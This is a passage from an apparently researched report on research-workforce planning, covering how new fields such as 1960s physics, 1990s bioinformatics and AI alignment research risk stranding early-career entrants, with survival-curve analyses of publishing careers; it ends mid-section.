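# How new research fields can train and employ early-career researchers without stranding them

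## What it means to strand an entrant

A new research field has to train people before it has many permanent jobs for them. Training takes years, but funding for the jobs can appear or disappear in a single budget. When that funding falls short, most of the loss falls on entrants, meaning people in their first years of work or training in the field, who cannot get back the years they have already put in.

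Physics was an old subject by the 1960s, but it had grown so fast in the United States since the war that it ran into the same problem. American universities awarded 500 physics PhDs in 1955, 1,000 in 1965 and more than 1,500 in 1970, according to Physics Today (2018). In 1962 the placement service of the American Institute of Physics listed 514 jobs and registered 449 PhDs. In 1968 it had 253 jobs for 989 applicants, and in 1971 it had 53 for 1,053. The ratios are rough because the register covered only the employers and physicists who chose to use it. Still, a student who started a doctorate in the mid-1960s because of the early figures graduated into a much worse job market. Kaiser (2012), in *Booms, Busts, and the World of Ideas*, attributes the collapse to events outside the laboratory: Pentagon doubts about paying for campus research, the end of draft deferments for students, détente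 with the Soviet Union, and federal spending cuts in the stagnant economy of the early 1970s.

Economists often explain such swings with the cobweb model, named for the pattern it makes on a graph of wages against numbers employed. The National Academy of Engineering's *Understanding the Educational and Career Pathways of Engineers* (2018) describes how it works for engineers. When demand jumps, wages rise and employers complain of a shortage, because training new engineers takes years. The higher wages attract more students, who graduate together about four years later. Wages then fall, and people talk of a glut. Enrolment drops, which leads to the next shortage.

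How badly entrants are stranded depends partly on whether students look ahead. Ryoo and Rosen (2004), in *The Engineering Labor Market*, found that a model with partly forward-looking students fitted the American engineering data. Blume-Kohout and Clack (2013), in *Are Graduate Students Rational?*, found that biomedical students responded to conditions at the time they enrolled. The budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, rose from about $13.7 billion in 1998 to almost $28.1 billion in 2004. Each additional student place the NIH funded brought in, on average, one more new student that year. A doctorate in these subjects typically takes more than five years, so the extra PhDs reached the job market just as the funding stalled. It is hard to blame the students, since professional forecasters did no better. The National Academies' *Forecasting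 Demand and Supply of Doctoral Scientists and Engineers* (2000) describes an official forecast of jobs for new PhDs that failed because the economy changed and the model left out wage adjustments, immigration and movement between fields.

Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024), in *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, used tax and census records to study who loses work when research funding is interrupted. They looked at laboratories whose main NIH grant came up for renewal. The NIH renewed every grant in the sample, but more than a fifth of the renewals came over 30 days late. In laboratories with only one such grant, a late renewal made graduate students and postdocs (researchers in temporary posts after the doctorate) 6.1 percentage points more likely to drop out of US employment, a rise of about 60%. They found no effect on faculty employment.

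### The definition and four test cases

An entrant is stranded when they have trained for a field, cannot get a lasting post in it, and can leave only at a large loss of pay, seniority or time. A lasting post has no fixed end date, or offers a realistic route to a job without one. It can be in a university, an institute, a company, a charity or a government. How large the loss must be is a matter of judgement, but it should be measured against where the person would have stood had they never entered the field.

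Three more terms help to apply the definition. Precarity is dependence on short contracts or grants that may not be followed by others. The OECD's *Reducing the precarity of academic research careers* uses a narrower term, "research precariat", for postdocs on fixed terms without prospects of permanent or continuous employment. Portability is the degree to which people's skills, reputation and credentials keep their value when they change field or employer, and it largely determines how much they lose by leaving. Absorption capacity is the number of entrants a field can place in lasting posts in a year, which depends on how many posts open up. A field that has 200 lasting posts, creates 20 more and loses 10 of its existing staff in a year can place 30 entrants. If it stops creating posts, it can place only 10, even if nobody loses a job.

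A postdoc on a fifth contract is in a precarious position, but so are most young researchers. Times Higher Education, citing OECD figures, reported that three-quarters of corresponding authors under 34 were in fixed-term posts. Whether the postdoc is also stranded depends on how hard it would be to leave, and leaving tends to get harder with age. The OECD report, quoted in Campus Morning Mail's *Research precariat pain*, warns that people who fail to establish themselves in academia "may find it rather late to move to other careers."

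Germany has tried to deal with such chains of contracts by law. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Befristungsrechts im Wissenschaftsbereich* (2026), a government bill on fixed-term contracts in science, acknowledges that a 2016 reform had no lasting effect. Through 2020, contracts of under a year still made up at least a third of fixed-term contracts at universities. The bill would normally require a first postdoctoral contract to last at least two years, and would generally allow six years of fixed-term training contracts after the doctorate. Such a limit can make people leave while leaving is still fairly easy. But it creates no permanent posts, and the bill would still separately allow fixed-term contracts funded mainly by outside grants, so a sixth contract would remain possible.

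A trainee who leaves for an equally good job is not stranded, even if they never publish again. This matters when reading old surveys. In November 1970 the American Institute of Physics surveyed experienced PhDs who had used its placement service that year. Europhysics News (1971) reports that of the 202 who replied, 60% were using their physics extensively, 32% definitely were not and 7% were underemployed. Some of the 32% had surely taken a heavy loss and others may have done well, but the figures do not separate them. The public may still lose money when expensive training goes unused, which is a fair complaint but a different problem from stranding.

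A fellow who moves from one short fellowship to the next is harder to classify, because each award looks like a success. Someone who leaves a software job for six months loses very little. After four years, their former colleagues have moved up, their references are old and their savings may be gone, even though nothing went visibly wrong. Luck also affects who gets the next award. *Funding Landscape of Early-Career Scientists* (2026), a paper on space physics, draws on earlier studies of people who narrowly won or narrowly missed funding to argue that one missed opportunity can permanently alter a career. A serial fellow may therefore start out precarious and become stranded later, so it makes sense to check for this before each renewal.

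The last case is a researcher whose only funder closes, and who can lose a lasting post, or the hope of one, in a day. Tham and colleagues found that people in single-grant laboratories who stayed in the US workforce earned 20% less after a funding interruption than their continuously funded peers, while people in laboratories with several grants had no measurable loss. Gaps of more than 90 days did no more harm than shorter ones, which suggests that universities could not bridge even a brief lapse. All of those grants eventually resumed, so a permanent closure could well be worse.

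The whole field of astrobiology is exposed in the same way, because it relies heavily on NASA and the National Science Foundation. In *The Early Career Astrobiology Workforce Under Strain*, Dzurilla, Rizzo and colleagues (2026) surveyed the field's early-career researchers during a period of federal delays and cancellations. Of the 142 respondents with usable answers, 68.6% reported an effect on their current career and 89.3% reported one on their future career. The sample is small and self-selected. Researchers who worry about the future are also not necessarily stranded, since those who lose the field's only funder can still leave for a good job if another employer wants their skills.

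### Who gains from a larger intake

In American biomedicine, graduate students and postdocs do most of the laboratory work. Alberts, Kirschner and colleagues (2014), in *Rescuing US biomedical research from its systemic flaws*, point out that laboratory heads who want more research done take on more trainees, and over a career train far more scientists than are needed to replace them. The university also gains, because salaries on federal grants bring in overhead payments, and the government lets universities count debt on new buildings towards those payments. Neither the laboratory nor the university owes anything to a trainee who finds no job. Stephan and Black, in *Bioinformatics*, add that a plentiful supply of postdoctoral positions lets graduate schools show placements for their graduates, which hides the shortage of permanent jobs for a few more years.

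Funders get research at trainee wages, and they can easily report how many people they trained long before anyone knows where those people ended up. The programmes they support benefit in the same way, since a large cohort looks like growth and they rarely have to pay for its later failures from their own budgets. Companies hire from a pool that others have paid to train, and a larger pool holds wages down. When demand falls, they can stop recruiting. Jobs made up 44% of the advertisements outside the classified pages of Physics Today in January 1958, but only one of 116 in January 1975.

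People can strand entrants while doing their jobs in good faith. During the Cold War, American physicists and officials repeated a claim that the Soviet Union was producing two to three times as many graduates in science and engineering. Kaiser checked the source and found that the ratio held only for engineering, agriculture and health combined, excluding science and mathematics. In physics, the United States was ahead by two to one. The claim still helped the physicists lobbying for a 1958 law to get it passed. The law paid for about 1,750 new graduate fellowships a year, when the country was producing 2,500 PhDs a year in engineering, mathematics and the physical sciences combined.

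Entrants gain something too, since a larger intake admits people whom a smaller one would have turned away, and some of them do well. Even Alberts and colleagues, who want the system reformed, accept that it has produced great science. But only the entrants risk their own working years. In 1969, with the job market already failing, the editor of Physics Today wrote that finding a job was a responsibility "we would like to leave to the physicist himself." One graduate student replied that it would be dishonest to encourage people to study physics and then disown them.

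### Three ways in, and what each costs

People usually enter a new field through a degree programme, a fellowship or a direct hire. Bioinformatics, which applies computing to biological data, had all three in the late 1990s, a few years before its job market weakened.

A degree takes the most time, and pay is low during it and just after. Stephan and Black report that in 1995 the median salary for life scientists one or two years past the PhD, most of whom held postdocs, was $30,400, compared with $54,000 for computer scientists. Six to ten years after the PhD, computer scientists still earned 25% more. In return, the graduate has a credential that employers elsewhere recognise, though they may not value the specialism.

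A fellowship funds a particular person for a fixed term, from a few months to several years. Several American funders used postdoctoral grants to bring people from other subjects into bioinformatics. A fellowship is quicker than a second degree, but the entrant may have to give up a job to take it, and afterwards holds an award that people outside the field may never have heard of.

Direct hiring costs the entrant least at the start, because the salary begins on the first day. It may also have been the most common way into bioinformatics. Sixteen training programmes reported 53 placements in the year 1998–99, while the journal *Science* alone had carried 354 job advertisements in 1997. Stephan and Black conclude that many of the posts either went to outsiders or stayed empty. For example, the head of computational biology at the drug company Merck was a physicist. The risk to the entrant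 comes later, because someone who has learned the field inside one company may have few publications and know methods that only that company uses.

### Alignment research, and the limits of comparison

Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend, and to detect when they do not. Many of its researchers work at AI companies, and others work in charities, independent institutes, university groups, and government bodies that test AI systems. However many people enter in a given year, they face the same problem that physicists and biologists faced. A company or donor can change its plans much faster than anyone can finish a doctorate, and AI systems change so quickly that a specialism may be out of date before the person trained in it finds a job. The field is probably much easier to leave for an entrant who can build and train models, a skill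 many employers want, than for one who has spent three years on a theoretical question specific to the field.

The historical evidence is biased because the fields that left good records are mostly the ones that became established. Physics had an institute that kept a register of jobs and applicants, and biomedicine has national surveys of doctorates going back decades. A field that faded may have had no professional society to count its trainees, and their later careers are recorded, if anywhere, under other subjects. The worst cases of stranding are therefore hidden. Waiting for a lasting post also looks wiser than it was, since such posts did eventually arrive in the fields we can study. Causes are hard to identify too. Even if every successful field ran large fellowship schemes, we couldn't conclude that the schemes helped, because the failed fields may have run them as well.

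Even the well-documented cases may not generalise. Kaiser shows that after the Soviet satellite Sputnik, the yearly number of physics PhDs in Britain grew at the same rate as PhDs in all subjects, with nothing like the American surge. A funder planning an intake would do better to treat the established fields as a favourable case than as a typical one.

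## Bioinformatics from 1995 to 2005: shortage, training boom and weak job market

Bioinformatics is one of the favourable cases, because the field survived and is now part of ordinary biology. But it went from a shortage of trained people to a weak job market in about five years. Paula Stephan and Grant Black, economists at Georgia State University, tracked what employers, universities and students did by counting job advertisements and surveying training programmes during the shortage and after it.

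Bishop, who edited one of the field's journals from its launch in 2000, recalls in *Twenty-five years of briefings in bioinformatics* (2026) that "bioinformatics" then had a fairly narrow meaning. It covered analysing DNA and protein sequences, building databases to hold them, and writing algorithms to compare sequences or predict where genes lie. The need for people who could do this work grew with the output of sequencing machines. GenBank, a public database of DNA sequences, grew from 606 sequences in 1982 to 22.3 million in 2002, according to *Information Technology's Role in Life Sciences Research & Development* (Ingram and Gill, 2003).

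Demand for bioinformaticians jumped in the mid-1990s, several years before the full human genome was available. Laboratories had begun to produce expressed sequence tags, short stretches of sequence copied from the genes active in a cell, which let researchers identify new genes almost daily. The law on patenting genes was unsettled, and companies rushed to claim them. Searls (2007), in *A View from the Dark Side*, recalls that the drug company SmithKline Beecham paid $125 million for a supply of sequence tag data and then had to find people who could use it.

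### A shortage led by companies

To measure demand, Stephan and Black counted the bioinformatics and computational biology positions advertised in the journal *Science*. There were 209 in 1996 and 354 in 1997, a rise of 69%. Two special biotechnology supplements dominated by SmithKline Beecham could have distorted the count, but without them the monthly average still more than doubled, from 12 to 25.

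About 63% of the organisations that advertised in each year were firms. Only 36 universities advertised during the two years, and only three of them did so in both years, while 29 firms did. Most jobs called for a doctorate, either in a science (preferably molecular biology) or in computer science, and experience of programming or bioinformatics, a combination few people had. In June 1996 SmithKline Beecham advertised that it had 30 people in the area and planned to double that number by 1997. In a later advertisement it had 40 and again planned to double, which Stephan and Black took as a sign that it could not fill its posts.

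In 1999 they also asked training programmes where their students had gone. Of the 21 programmes they had identified, 16 supplied data, and eight of those had students who took jobs in the year to March 1999. These eight had placed 53 people: 23 with master's degrees, 14 postdocs, 13 new PhDs and three with undergraduate degrees. The programmes could name the employers of 42. Thirty-four of these people were in the private sector, including four who had started their own firms. Seven had gone to academic institutions and one to a government-sponsored institution.

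The scientific press reported salaries of $65,000 for people with the best master's training and at least $90,000 for PhDs. The survey results were more mixed. Of the 19 master's graduates with a reported salary, seven earned between $40,000 and $50,000 and ten earned more than $60,000. Seven of the eight PhDs earned more than $70,000, over twice what a life scientist typically earned just after the doctorate. These numbers are very small, and the programmes gave salaries for only about seven in ten hires. Only one of the eight programmes reported that companies had hired students before they could finish their degrees, contrary to a popular story at the time.

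### SmithKline Beecham and the fear of losing teachers

Companies were hiring professors as well as students. In 1995 SmithKline Beecham recruited David Searls from the University of Pennsylvania. It soon hired Randall Smith from Baylor College of Medicine, James Fickett from the government laboratory at Los Alamos, and Chris Rawlings from a London cancer charity, the Imperial Cancer Research Fund. Scientists began to worry that the field was "eating its seed corn", because each departure left fewer professors to train the next students. Stephan and Black found some support for this worry. Baylor's programme reportedly ran into difficulty after Smith left, and the remaining faculty at Pennsylvania were stretched.

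Searls later recalled that appointment committees at Pennsylvania had struggled to decide whether he belonged in biology or computer science, and that raising grants took up much of his time. SmithKline Beecham offered him "unlimited" headcount to build a group. He concedes that companies took a lot of people, but thinks this mattered little compared with the growth of the whole field. In his view, company hiring did far more good than harm because it convinced universities that the subject was worth teaching.

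Searls ran one of the groups that did the hiring, so he is not a neutral judge. But the later growth in programmes suggests that the shortage of teachers did not last. Pennsylvania itself went on to offer undergraduate and master's degrees in the subject, and by 1999 it had by far the largest undergraduate programme in the survey. The losses probably did most harm to students who were part-way through a small programme when its professor left.

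### Why universities responded slowly

Universities were slow to open programmes despite these high salaries. In 1999 the United States had nine doctoral programmes in computational biology, compared with about 194 in biochemistry and molecular biology. Stephan and Black gave four explanations: professors had little incentive to start programmes, life-science departments did not respond much to demand from industry, the subject spanned several departments, and there was no quick way to retrain existing scientists.

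The argument about incentives depends on the difference between research grants and training grants. Life-science professors rely on research grants to pay for equipment, students and postdocs, and at many medical schools for their own salaries. A professor who can win a research grant in a new area has an immediate reason to recruit students into it. A training grant goes to a department or group, so somebody has to persuade busy, competitive colleagues to design a programme together. Funders had put most of their targeted money for bioinformatics into training. The NIH was supporting more than 25,000 research grants a year, but only 96 of its standard grants to individual investigators listed computational biology as a keyword. Of about 400 active early-career grants at the National Science Foundation (NSF) in 1996, only six seemed directly related to the field.

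Stephan and Black wanted funders to keep training grants and add targeted research money. They thought training grants might work best in the long run, but research money would get professors' attention sooner. But life-science departments had already grown in response to research money, and had produced more PhDs than there were independent posts. Research grants in bioinformatics might have attracted students faster without creating more permanent jobs for them.

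Departments that grow with their grants have little reason to track what companies need. Professors in engineering and computer science were used to sending graduates into industry, but in the life sciences few new PhDs went straight to a company, and those who wanted to move early in their careers faced some stigma. Plenty of applicants still hoped to run their own laboratories, so departments could fill their places without changing what they taught.

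Bioinformatics also needed teachers of biology, mathematics and computing, who often worked in different colleges of the same university. They had to agree on who would advise students, which department would get any new posts, and who would judge candidates for promotion. Michael Ashburner of the European Bioinformatics Institute wanted more money for master's programmes, since almost everyone in the field had trained in something else. But many life scientists looked down on the master's as a final degree.

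The remaining possibility was to retrain people who already had doctorates. Computer scientists were too well paid to want a second training in biology. Biologists had good reason to switch, but many lacked the mathematics. When Pennsylvania offered two postdoctoral positions in computational biology, more than 200 people applied, but the programme's director thought that fewer than a handful were qualified. Stephan and Black also found that none of five highly rated biology departments formally required mathematics for entry to graduate school. The field therefore had far more willing applicants than it needed but too few qualified ones, and a funder who looked only at the number of applicants would have missed the shortage.

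### The training boom

Universities eventually responded. Stephan and Black repeated their survey in 2003 for the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, an American charity, and reported the results in 2004. Between 1999 and 2003, the number of known programmes rose from 21 to 74, and enrolment in the programmes that answered the survey rose from 169 to 881. Doctoral programmes increased from nine to 24, and master's programmes increased more than sixfold.

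Most of these programmes were very new. Among the master's programmes that gave a starting date, seven began in 1999, seven in 2000, and nine between 2001 and 2003. Seven doctoral programmes began in 1999 and seven more from 2000 onwards. Companies had been complaining of a shortage since at least 1996, so a student who joined one of the first new doctoral programmes would have graduated most of a decade after the complaints began. The cobweb model predicts this kind of delay, and the universities' slow start made it longer.

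Master's degrees probably grew fastest because they avoided some of the obstacles. A department could start one without first winning a research grant, and fourteen of the master's programmes in the 2003 survey got at least 95% of their money from inside the university. The Sloan Foundation also helped pay for a new kind of degree, the professional science master's, which combined two years of science with some business training and an internship or workplace project. Twelve of these were in bioinformatics. Across all subjects, the foundation spent $11 million on almost 100 programmes after 1997, according to *Help Wanted* (Hubbard, 2005).

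The Sloan degrees had some safeguards that doctoral programmes often lacked. To use the official name, a programme generally had to have an industry advisory board and commit to tracking its graduates for five years. By 2002, 91% of the first graduates had full-time jobs in their field, and two-thirds earned at least $50,000. This is a good result for a recession, but it comes from a survey that Sloan funded and covers every subject in the scheme, not just bioinformatics. The first graduates also faced less competition than those who followed. Almost half of the graduates were unsure whether employers would value the degree.

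Stephan and Black asked universities about demand from students. Of the 44 institutions that responded, 22 described it as great. One had 170 applicants for 16 graduate places and expected more the following year. More than a third of the institutions were considering further levels of training. Having many applicants is a reasonable sign that a course will fill, but it is weaker evidence that graduates will find jobs, because the applicants were relying on the same press reports as everyone else.

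### The forecast of 20,000 jobs

Many of those reports contained the same number. In April 2001, Stone's Newsweek article *Wanted: Hot Industry Seeks Supergeeks* cited "one study" as estimating that the industry would need 20,000 highly trained workers by 2005. Stone did not name the study or explain its method. Stephan and Black found the figure elsewhere as an NSF forecast, including in Forbes in March 2001, in Time in April 2002, and on a San Jose State University web page for bioinformatics courses. They could cite only these repetitions, not an original source.

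People should have been more skeptical of the figure of 20,000. In 1997, at the height of the shortage, employers advertised 354 positions in *Science*, which is a lower bound on the number of openings but far below 20,000. Ingram and Gill, economists at the US Department of Commerce, describe a government survey of about 1,000 firms that used biotechnology. These firms added 1,236 jobs for computer specialists between 2000 and 2002, an increase of 20%, which implies a total of about 7,400. The comparison is only approximate, because some bioinformaticians would have had other job titles and many computer specialists were not bioinformaticians.

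Company records also cast doubt on the forecast of 20,000 bioinformatics jobs in the United States. *The emergence of commercial genomics* (Wiechers, Perin and Cook-Deegan, 2013) collected financial data on publicly traded genomics firms worldwide. In 2004, the firms that reported staff numbers employed almost 28,000 people in all jobs, from laboratory work to sales. The forecast number of US jobs was about 70% of that total. Drug companies, private firms and universities also employed bioinformaticians, so 20,000 was not impossible, but the forecast was a poor basis for choosing a degree.

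Salary figures also stayed in circulation after the job market had weakened. In 2003, Ingram and Gill cited starting salaries of $65,000 to $90,000 as evidence of strong demand. They took the figures from Stephan and Black, who had taken them from press reports in the 1990s. By the time the figures appeared in a government publication, employers had already cut back.

Better-informed people were also optimistic. A bioinformatics consultant said in MIT Technology Review's *Boom amidst Bust* (September 2001) that companies and universities could find only about half the people they needed. Searls, by then at GlaxoSmithKline, said that the field was growing "by almost any measure." After the dot-com collapse, a Sloan Foundation contribution to a National Academies volume still gave bioinformatics as its example of a very tight labour market, while warning that long-range labour forecasts were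 notoriously problematic. Stephan and Black had recommended in the 1990s that universities tell applicants what had become of earlier students, and even a few dozen such outcomes would have been more useful than a national forecast.

### The weak market

Employers advertised fewer bioinformatics positions in *Science* in 2003 than in 1997. Stephan and Black found declines at every level of training and experience. Postings on bioplanet.com, a website for the field, also fell between 2002 and 2003. Salaries had risen since 1999, but the large premium employers once paid for bioinformatics skills had almost disappeared. Interviews with seven companies confirmed that the market had weakened.

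The stock market had supplied part of the money for the earlier hiring. The 15 largest genomics firms lost about four-fifths of their value when the bubble burst in late 2000 and early 2001, according to Wiechers and colleagues. Washington Technology (2004), citing a study by the accountants Ernst and Young, reported that the fall in share prices had left many biotechnology companies severely short of cash. The bioinformatician Lincoln Stein gave the opening talk at an industry conference in February 2003. In *Bioinformatics: alive and kicking* (Stein, 2008), he recalls that companies realised that year that they had overinvested and began large-scale layoffs. He adds that the publisher behind the conference cancelled a planned series of textbooks and never held the event again.

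New graduates had particular trouble finding work because many of the remaining company jobs required considerable experience. They had this trouble even though the 2004 report found that the number of people who had finished bioinformatics programmes over the previous five years was still fairly small compared with the number of advertised positions. Experienced people who had just lost their jobs could apply for a post that required five years in a drug company, but a 25-year-old with a new master's degree could not.

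Programmes reported little change since 1999 in the number of people they had placed, except for master's graduates. Most of the new programmes had barely begun to produce graduates. The weak market of 2003 therefore came mainly from a fall in demand, and the full effect of the training boom was still to come. Black and Stephan (2005), in *Bioinformatics Training Programs Are Hot but the Labor Market Is Not*, warned that a sizeable number of students would soon finish. The field's professional society, ISCB, ran a workshop that year, and its *Education Workshop, Friday, December 9* quoted both this article and an earlier one that described recruitment as "tougher for new graduates".

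Universities had become the strongest source of demand, especially for PhDs, because they wanted staff for the new programmes and for a wider range of research. Some of these jobs existed only because of the training boom, so universities would have needed fewer teachers if students had stopped applying. A training boom can therefore make a field look healthier than it is for a few years, as can a growing supply of postdoctoral positions.

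### How much the surveys can show

The number of programmes clearly grew, but the enrolment figures are rough. In 2003, 44 of the 74 institutions (59.5%) responded to the survey. Of the 21 programmes in the original survey, 18 replied, compared with 26 of the 53 newer ones. Total enrolment was therefore higher than the 881 reported, perhaps much higher. The counts of graduates and placements should be more reliable, because many of the programmes that did not reply were too new to have any graduates.

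Job advertisements are a weaker measure, because a company can advertise a post and never fill it, or fill one without advertising. Employers were also moving recruitment online during these years, which would have reduced advertisements in a printed journal even if hiring had stayed the same. Postings on bioplanet.com fell too, which makes the move online less likely to be the whole explanation, but one website over one year is weak evidence.

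Employment records show a different trend from the advertisements. Wiechers and colleagues found that staff numbers at the top 15 genomics firms rose both before and after the bubble, passing 17,000 in 2004. Employment across all the public firms may have dipped between 2001 and 2002, although missing data could explain some of the dip, and it reached its highest level of the period in 2004. Searls likewise wrote in 2007 that demand from drug companies had steadied and had not appreciably declined.

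Part of the disagreement comes from which firms the researchers could observe. Wiechers and colleagues chose the top 15 firms by their value in 2004, which excluded any that had collapsed by then. Their employment figures also omit private companies, and almost 30% of the private firms in their database worked in bioinformatics or data mining. Searls himself says that most of the bioinformatics start-ups of the 1990s did not last. The employment figures therefore leave out the companies most likely to have laid off bioinformaticians.

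Employment records show how many people have jobs, while advertisements give some idea of how many jobs are open. A company that keeps all 40 of its bioinformaticians and stops recruiting looks stable in the employment records but has no openings for new graduates. The advertisements, despite their faults, are probably the better guide to what entrants faced.

Neither survey followed individuals over time. Stephan and Black could show that jobs were becoming scarcer, but not how many graduates failed to find one, how long they searched, or what they earned if they left the field.

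### What happened after the low point

The industry's finances had begun to improve before Black and Stephan's article appeared in 2005. Washington Technology described a rebound in 2003 and 2004 as biotechnology companies brought new medicines through trials. Stein, who had predicted in his 2003 talk that bioinformatics would vanish as a separate discipline within ten years, wrote in 2008 that it had "recovered nicely". He counted at least 74 degree programmes in the United States and Canada, the same number that Stephan and Black had found for 2003. The two lists used different methods and covered different areas, but together they suggest that the number of programmes had stopped growing and that most had not closed.

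Pay did not return to its old level. In 2008 a survey of self-described bioinformaticians found a median income of $70,000 in North America, while another survey put the median for all American life scientists at $85,000. Stein warns that the surveys are not comparable, and differences in age or seniority could explain the gap. Still, he thinks the six-figure starting salaries of the boom are unlikely to come back.

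The next rise in demand came from cheaper sequencing. *The real cost of sequencing* (2016) explains that when a laboratory can produce data much more cheaply, a larger share of its costs and effort goes into analysis. Stein reported that by 2008 one machine could produce 1.7 billion letters of DNA, more than half the length of the human genome, in two or three days. In Science Careers' *An Explosion of Bioinformatics Careers*, Jim Zheng, a professor at the University of Texas, also attributed the growth in jobs to cheaper sequencing. In 2015, Biomedical Computation Review described "a seller's market" for biomedical data scientists.

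Some of these later reports need the same caution as those of 2001. *Biomedical Computation Review* was published by an NIH-funded centre for biomedical data, and UC San Diego's *Employment Prospects*, which promises "enormous demand", is a page for prospective students. The San Diego page also cites a better source, a working group advising the director of the NIH, which likewise recognised a shortage of biomedical scientists with computing skills. *Bioinformatics Curriculum Guidelines* (2014), by a task force of the field's professional society, reports a survey of 29 directors of bioinformatics core facilities, the university units that analyse data for other researchers. The skills these employers most wanted were often the ones their recent recruits lacked. A shortage of particular skills can exist even when some graduates are unemployed.

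Some of the people who benefited from the recovery were not specialists in bioinformatics. When Stein recruited research leaders for a new computing department in Toronto, almost all the young candidates asked about laboratory space. They saw themselves as biologists who used computing, and he concluded that a career in data management alone was too narrow for them. In *Rise and Demise of Bioinformatics*, Ouzounis (2012) found that appearances of the word "bioinformatics" in Google's news results had fallen almost sixfold in seven years. He attributed this mainly to the field's success, because computing had spread through so much of biology that a separate name was less useful.

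Students in 2003 probably faced several difficult years, followed by a much better market. Someone who finished a master's in 2004 and found work in programming or statistics could have come back to biology when demand returned. Graduates who had learned only to manage sequence databases would have had less to offer, since ordinary biologists were learning to do this themselves. A new PhD who spent the weak years in a postdoc may have stayed in the field, but with low pay and a later start. These are inferences from what happened to the field, and they leave out anyone who gave up before 2008.

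Recovery also depended on having employers nearby. In 2006 Pakistan's Higher Education Commission set out a curriculum for a bachelor's degree in bioinformatics. *The Development of Computational Biology in Pakistan* (2011) estimated, from personal observation and interviews, that the country was producing roughly 250 bioinformatics graduates a year. Pakistan had no bioinformatics industry to hire them, and many of those who stayed in the subject went on to postgraduate study.

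## Measuring what becomes of entrants

The bioinformatics surveys did not follow individual graduates, which is slow and expensive. Several teams have instead used the publication dates of researchers' papers to reconstruct hundreds of thousands of careers. They usually present the result as a career survival curve, a graph of the share of a starting group still publishing after each year.

### How to build a survival curve

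An analyst starts by defining a cohort, such as everyone who published a first paper or finished a doctorate in 2000. Researchers rarely announce that they have stopped publishing, so the analyst must decide how long a gap counts as leaving. The analyst then plots the share of the cohort that remains each year.

*Quantifying attrition in science* (Kwiek and Szymula, 2024) followed 142,776 scientists in 38 OECD countries who first published in 2000. Of the 52,115 women, 2,530 left in the first year, so 95.1% remained. Of the 49,585 women still publishing, 3,985 left in the second year, so 92.0% remained. Multiplying the two shares gives 87.5% still publishing after two years. Repeating this step for each year produces a Kaplan–Meier curve. After ten years, 48.7% of women and 54.0% of men were still publishing.

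The multiplication helps with careers that have not ended when the data stop. Kwiek and Szymula had records up to 2022, and they treated anyone who had published in 2019 or later as still active, with an unknown leaving date. Statisticians call such a career "censored". It counts towards the curve only for as long as the analyst can observe it, so an unfinished career is not treated as a short one.

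The last few years of a curve are still the least reliable. A scientist who last published in 2005 had 17 years in which to reappear in these records, but one who last published in 2018 had only four. Among the men in the 2000 cohort, 4.6% of those remaining were counted as leaving in year 15 and 7.2% in year 19, though some of them had probably only paused.

### Have research careers become shorter?

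The best-known result comes from *Changing demographics of scientific careers* (Milojević, Radicchi and Walsh, 2018), which studied astronomy, ecology and robotics over half a century. The time it took for half of a cohort to leave fell from 35 years in the 1960s to five in the 2010s. Over the same period, the share of scientists who spent their whole career as supporting authors, without ever leading a paper, rose from 25% to 60%. The study covered 71,164 scientists in astronomy, 20,704 in ecology and 17,646 in robotics, according to Georgia Tech's *Study Finds Dramatic Growth in Numbers of “Supporting Scientists” on Research Teams*.

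*Competition and survival in modern academia* (Sidelmann and Grimstrup, 2025), a later study that traced 30,149 authors in theoretical physics, found the same trend but a much slower rate of loss. In every cohort that started before 1980, more than 70% were still publishing 12 years later, compared with fewer than half in some cohorts from the 2000s.

Their figures for string theory and quantum gravity cover a period when the speciality was growing. Of the 608 people who entered between 1985 and 1989, 449 (74%) had publishing careers of more than 12 years. Of the 831 who entered between 2000 and 2004, 524 (63%) did. The number of long careers rose by 75, while the number of people who dropped out almost doubled, from 159 to 307. A funder who counted only established researchers would have seen a healthy, growing speciality, even though a new entrant's chance of a long career had fallen.

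Kwiek and Szymula also found faster losses among newer scientists when they compared the 2000 cohort with 232,843 people who first published in 2010. Among men, 63.8% of the 2010 cohort were still publishing after five years, compared with 71.3% of the 2000 cohort. Among women, the share fell from 67.7% to 63.3% between the two cohorts. The gap between the cohorts is wider after nine years, but the five-year comparison is more reliable because people in both cohorts had plenty of time to return to publishing. In the 2010 cohort, the difference between men and women had almost vanished across all subjects combined, though it persisted in some, including biochemistry and medicine.

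*Consistent churn of early career researchers* (Boothby, Milojević and colleagues, 2022), a study of 3.5 million authors in the United States, provides the main evidence that partly conflicts with these findings. The mix of junior and senior researchers hardly changed between 1990 and 2010. About half of all active researchers had been publishing for five years or less, and about 35% for ten years or more. The share who published their last paper in a given year peaked in 1997 and then fell slightly. Careers in the United States therefore probably did not get steadily shorter throughout the period. This is compatible with the results for the 2010 cohort, because nearly all of its departures came after 2010, the last year the study analysed.

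Boothby and colleagues also found that, on average, 126 people entered the American research workforce for every 100 who left. They simulated 50 years under the conditions of 1997 and 50 years under the conditions of 2010. Each person was less likely to leave under the 2010 conditions than under the 1997 conditions, but more people eventually left each year because the workforce grew faster. Better retention therefore may not reduce the number of disappointed entrants if the intake keeps rising.

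The fall since the 1960s is well supported for the subjects studied, but the five-year figure should not be applied to other fields, because results vary widely with the data and rules used. *Gender differences in scientific careers* (2021) reports that 120,366 of 137,715 men who began publishing in 2000 (87%) were still active after five years. Kwiek and Szymula's figure for the same starting year was 71%.

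One difficulty is deciding whether leaving means leaving the field or leaving research altogether. Sidelmann and Grimstrup point out that Milojević and colleagues counted only papers in each discipline's principal journals. A roboticist who switched to publishing in medical journals would therefore appear to have left. Sidelmann and Grimstrup counted papers on any subject, so a string theorist who switched to climate modelling would appear to have stayed. A funder who wants to know whether a field keeps its people needs something like the narrower count, while an entrant who mainly wants a research career would learn more from the broader one.

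The two teams also disagree about whether early results can predict who will last. Milojević and colleagues found that early productivity was related to survival but did not predict it reliably, and neither did early citations or collaboration. Sidelmann and Grimstrup found that productivity and collaboration had become reliable predictors as competition increased. However, they measured a survivor's "early" output over 12 years and a leaver's only up to the time of leaving, so the survivors' figures may include their most productive postdoctoral years. This evidence gives little support to a programme that has to choose between people after 12 months.

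### Researchers who start between disciplines

New fields often form where older ones meet, and their first entrants may have trouble fitting into either. *Slow convergence* (Berkes, Marion and colleagues, 2024) tested whether these entrants have shorter careers. It followed 154,021 researchers who received a doctorate in a biomedical subject between 1970 and 2013, and treated five years without a paper as the end of a publishing career.

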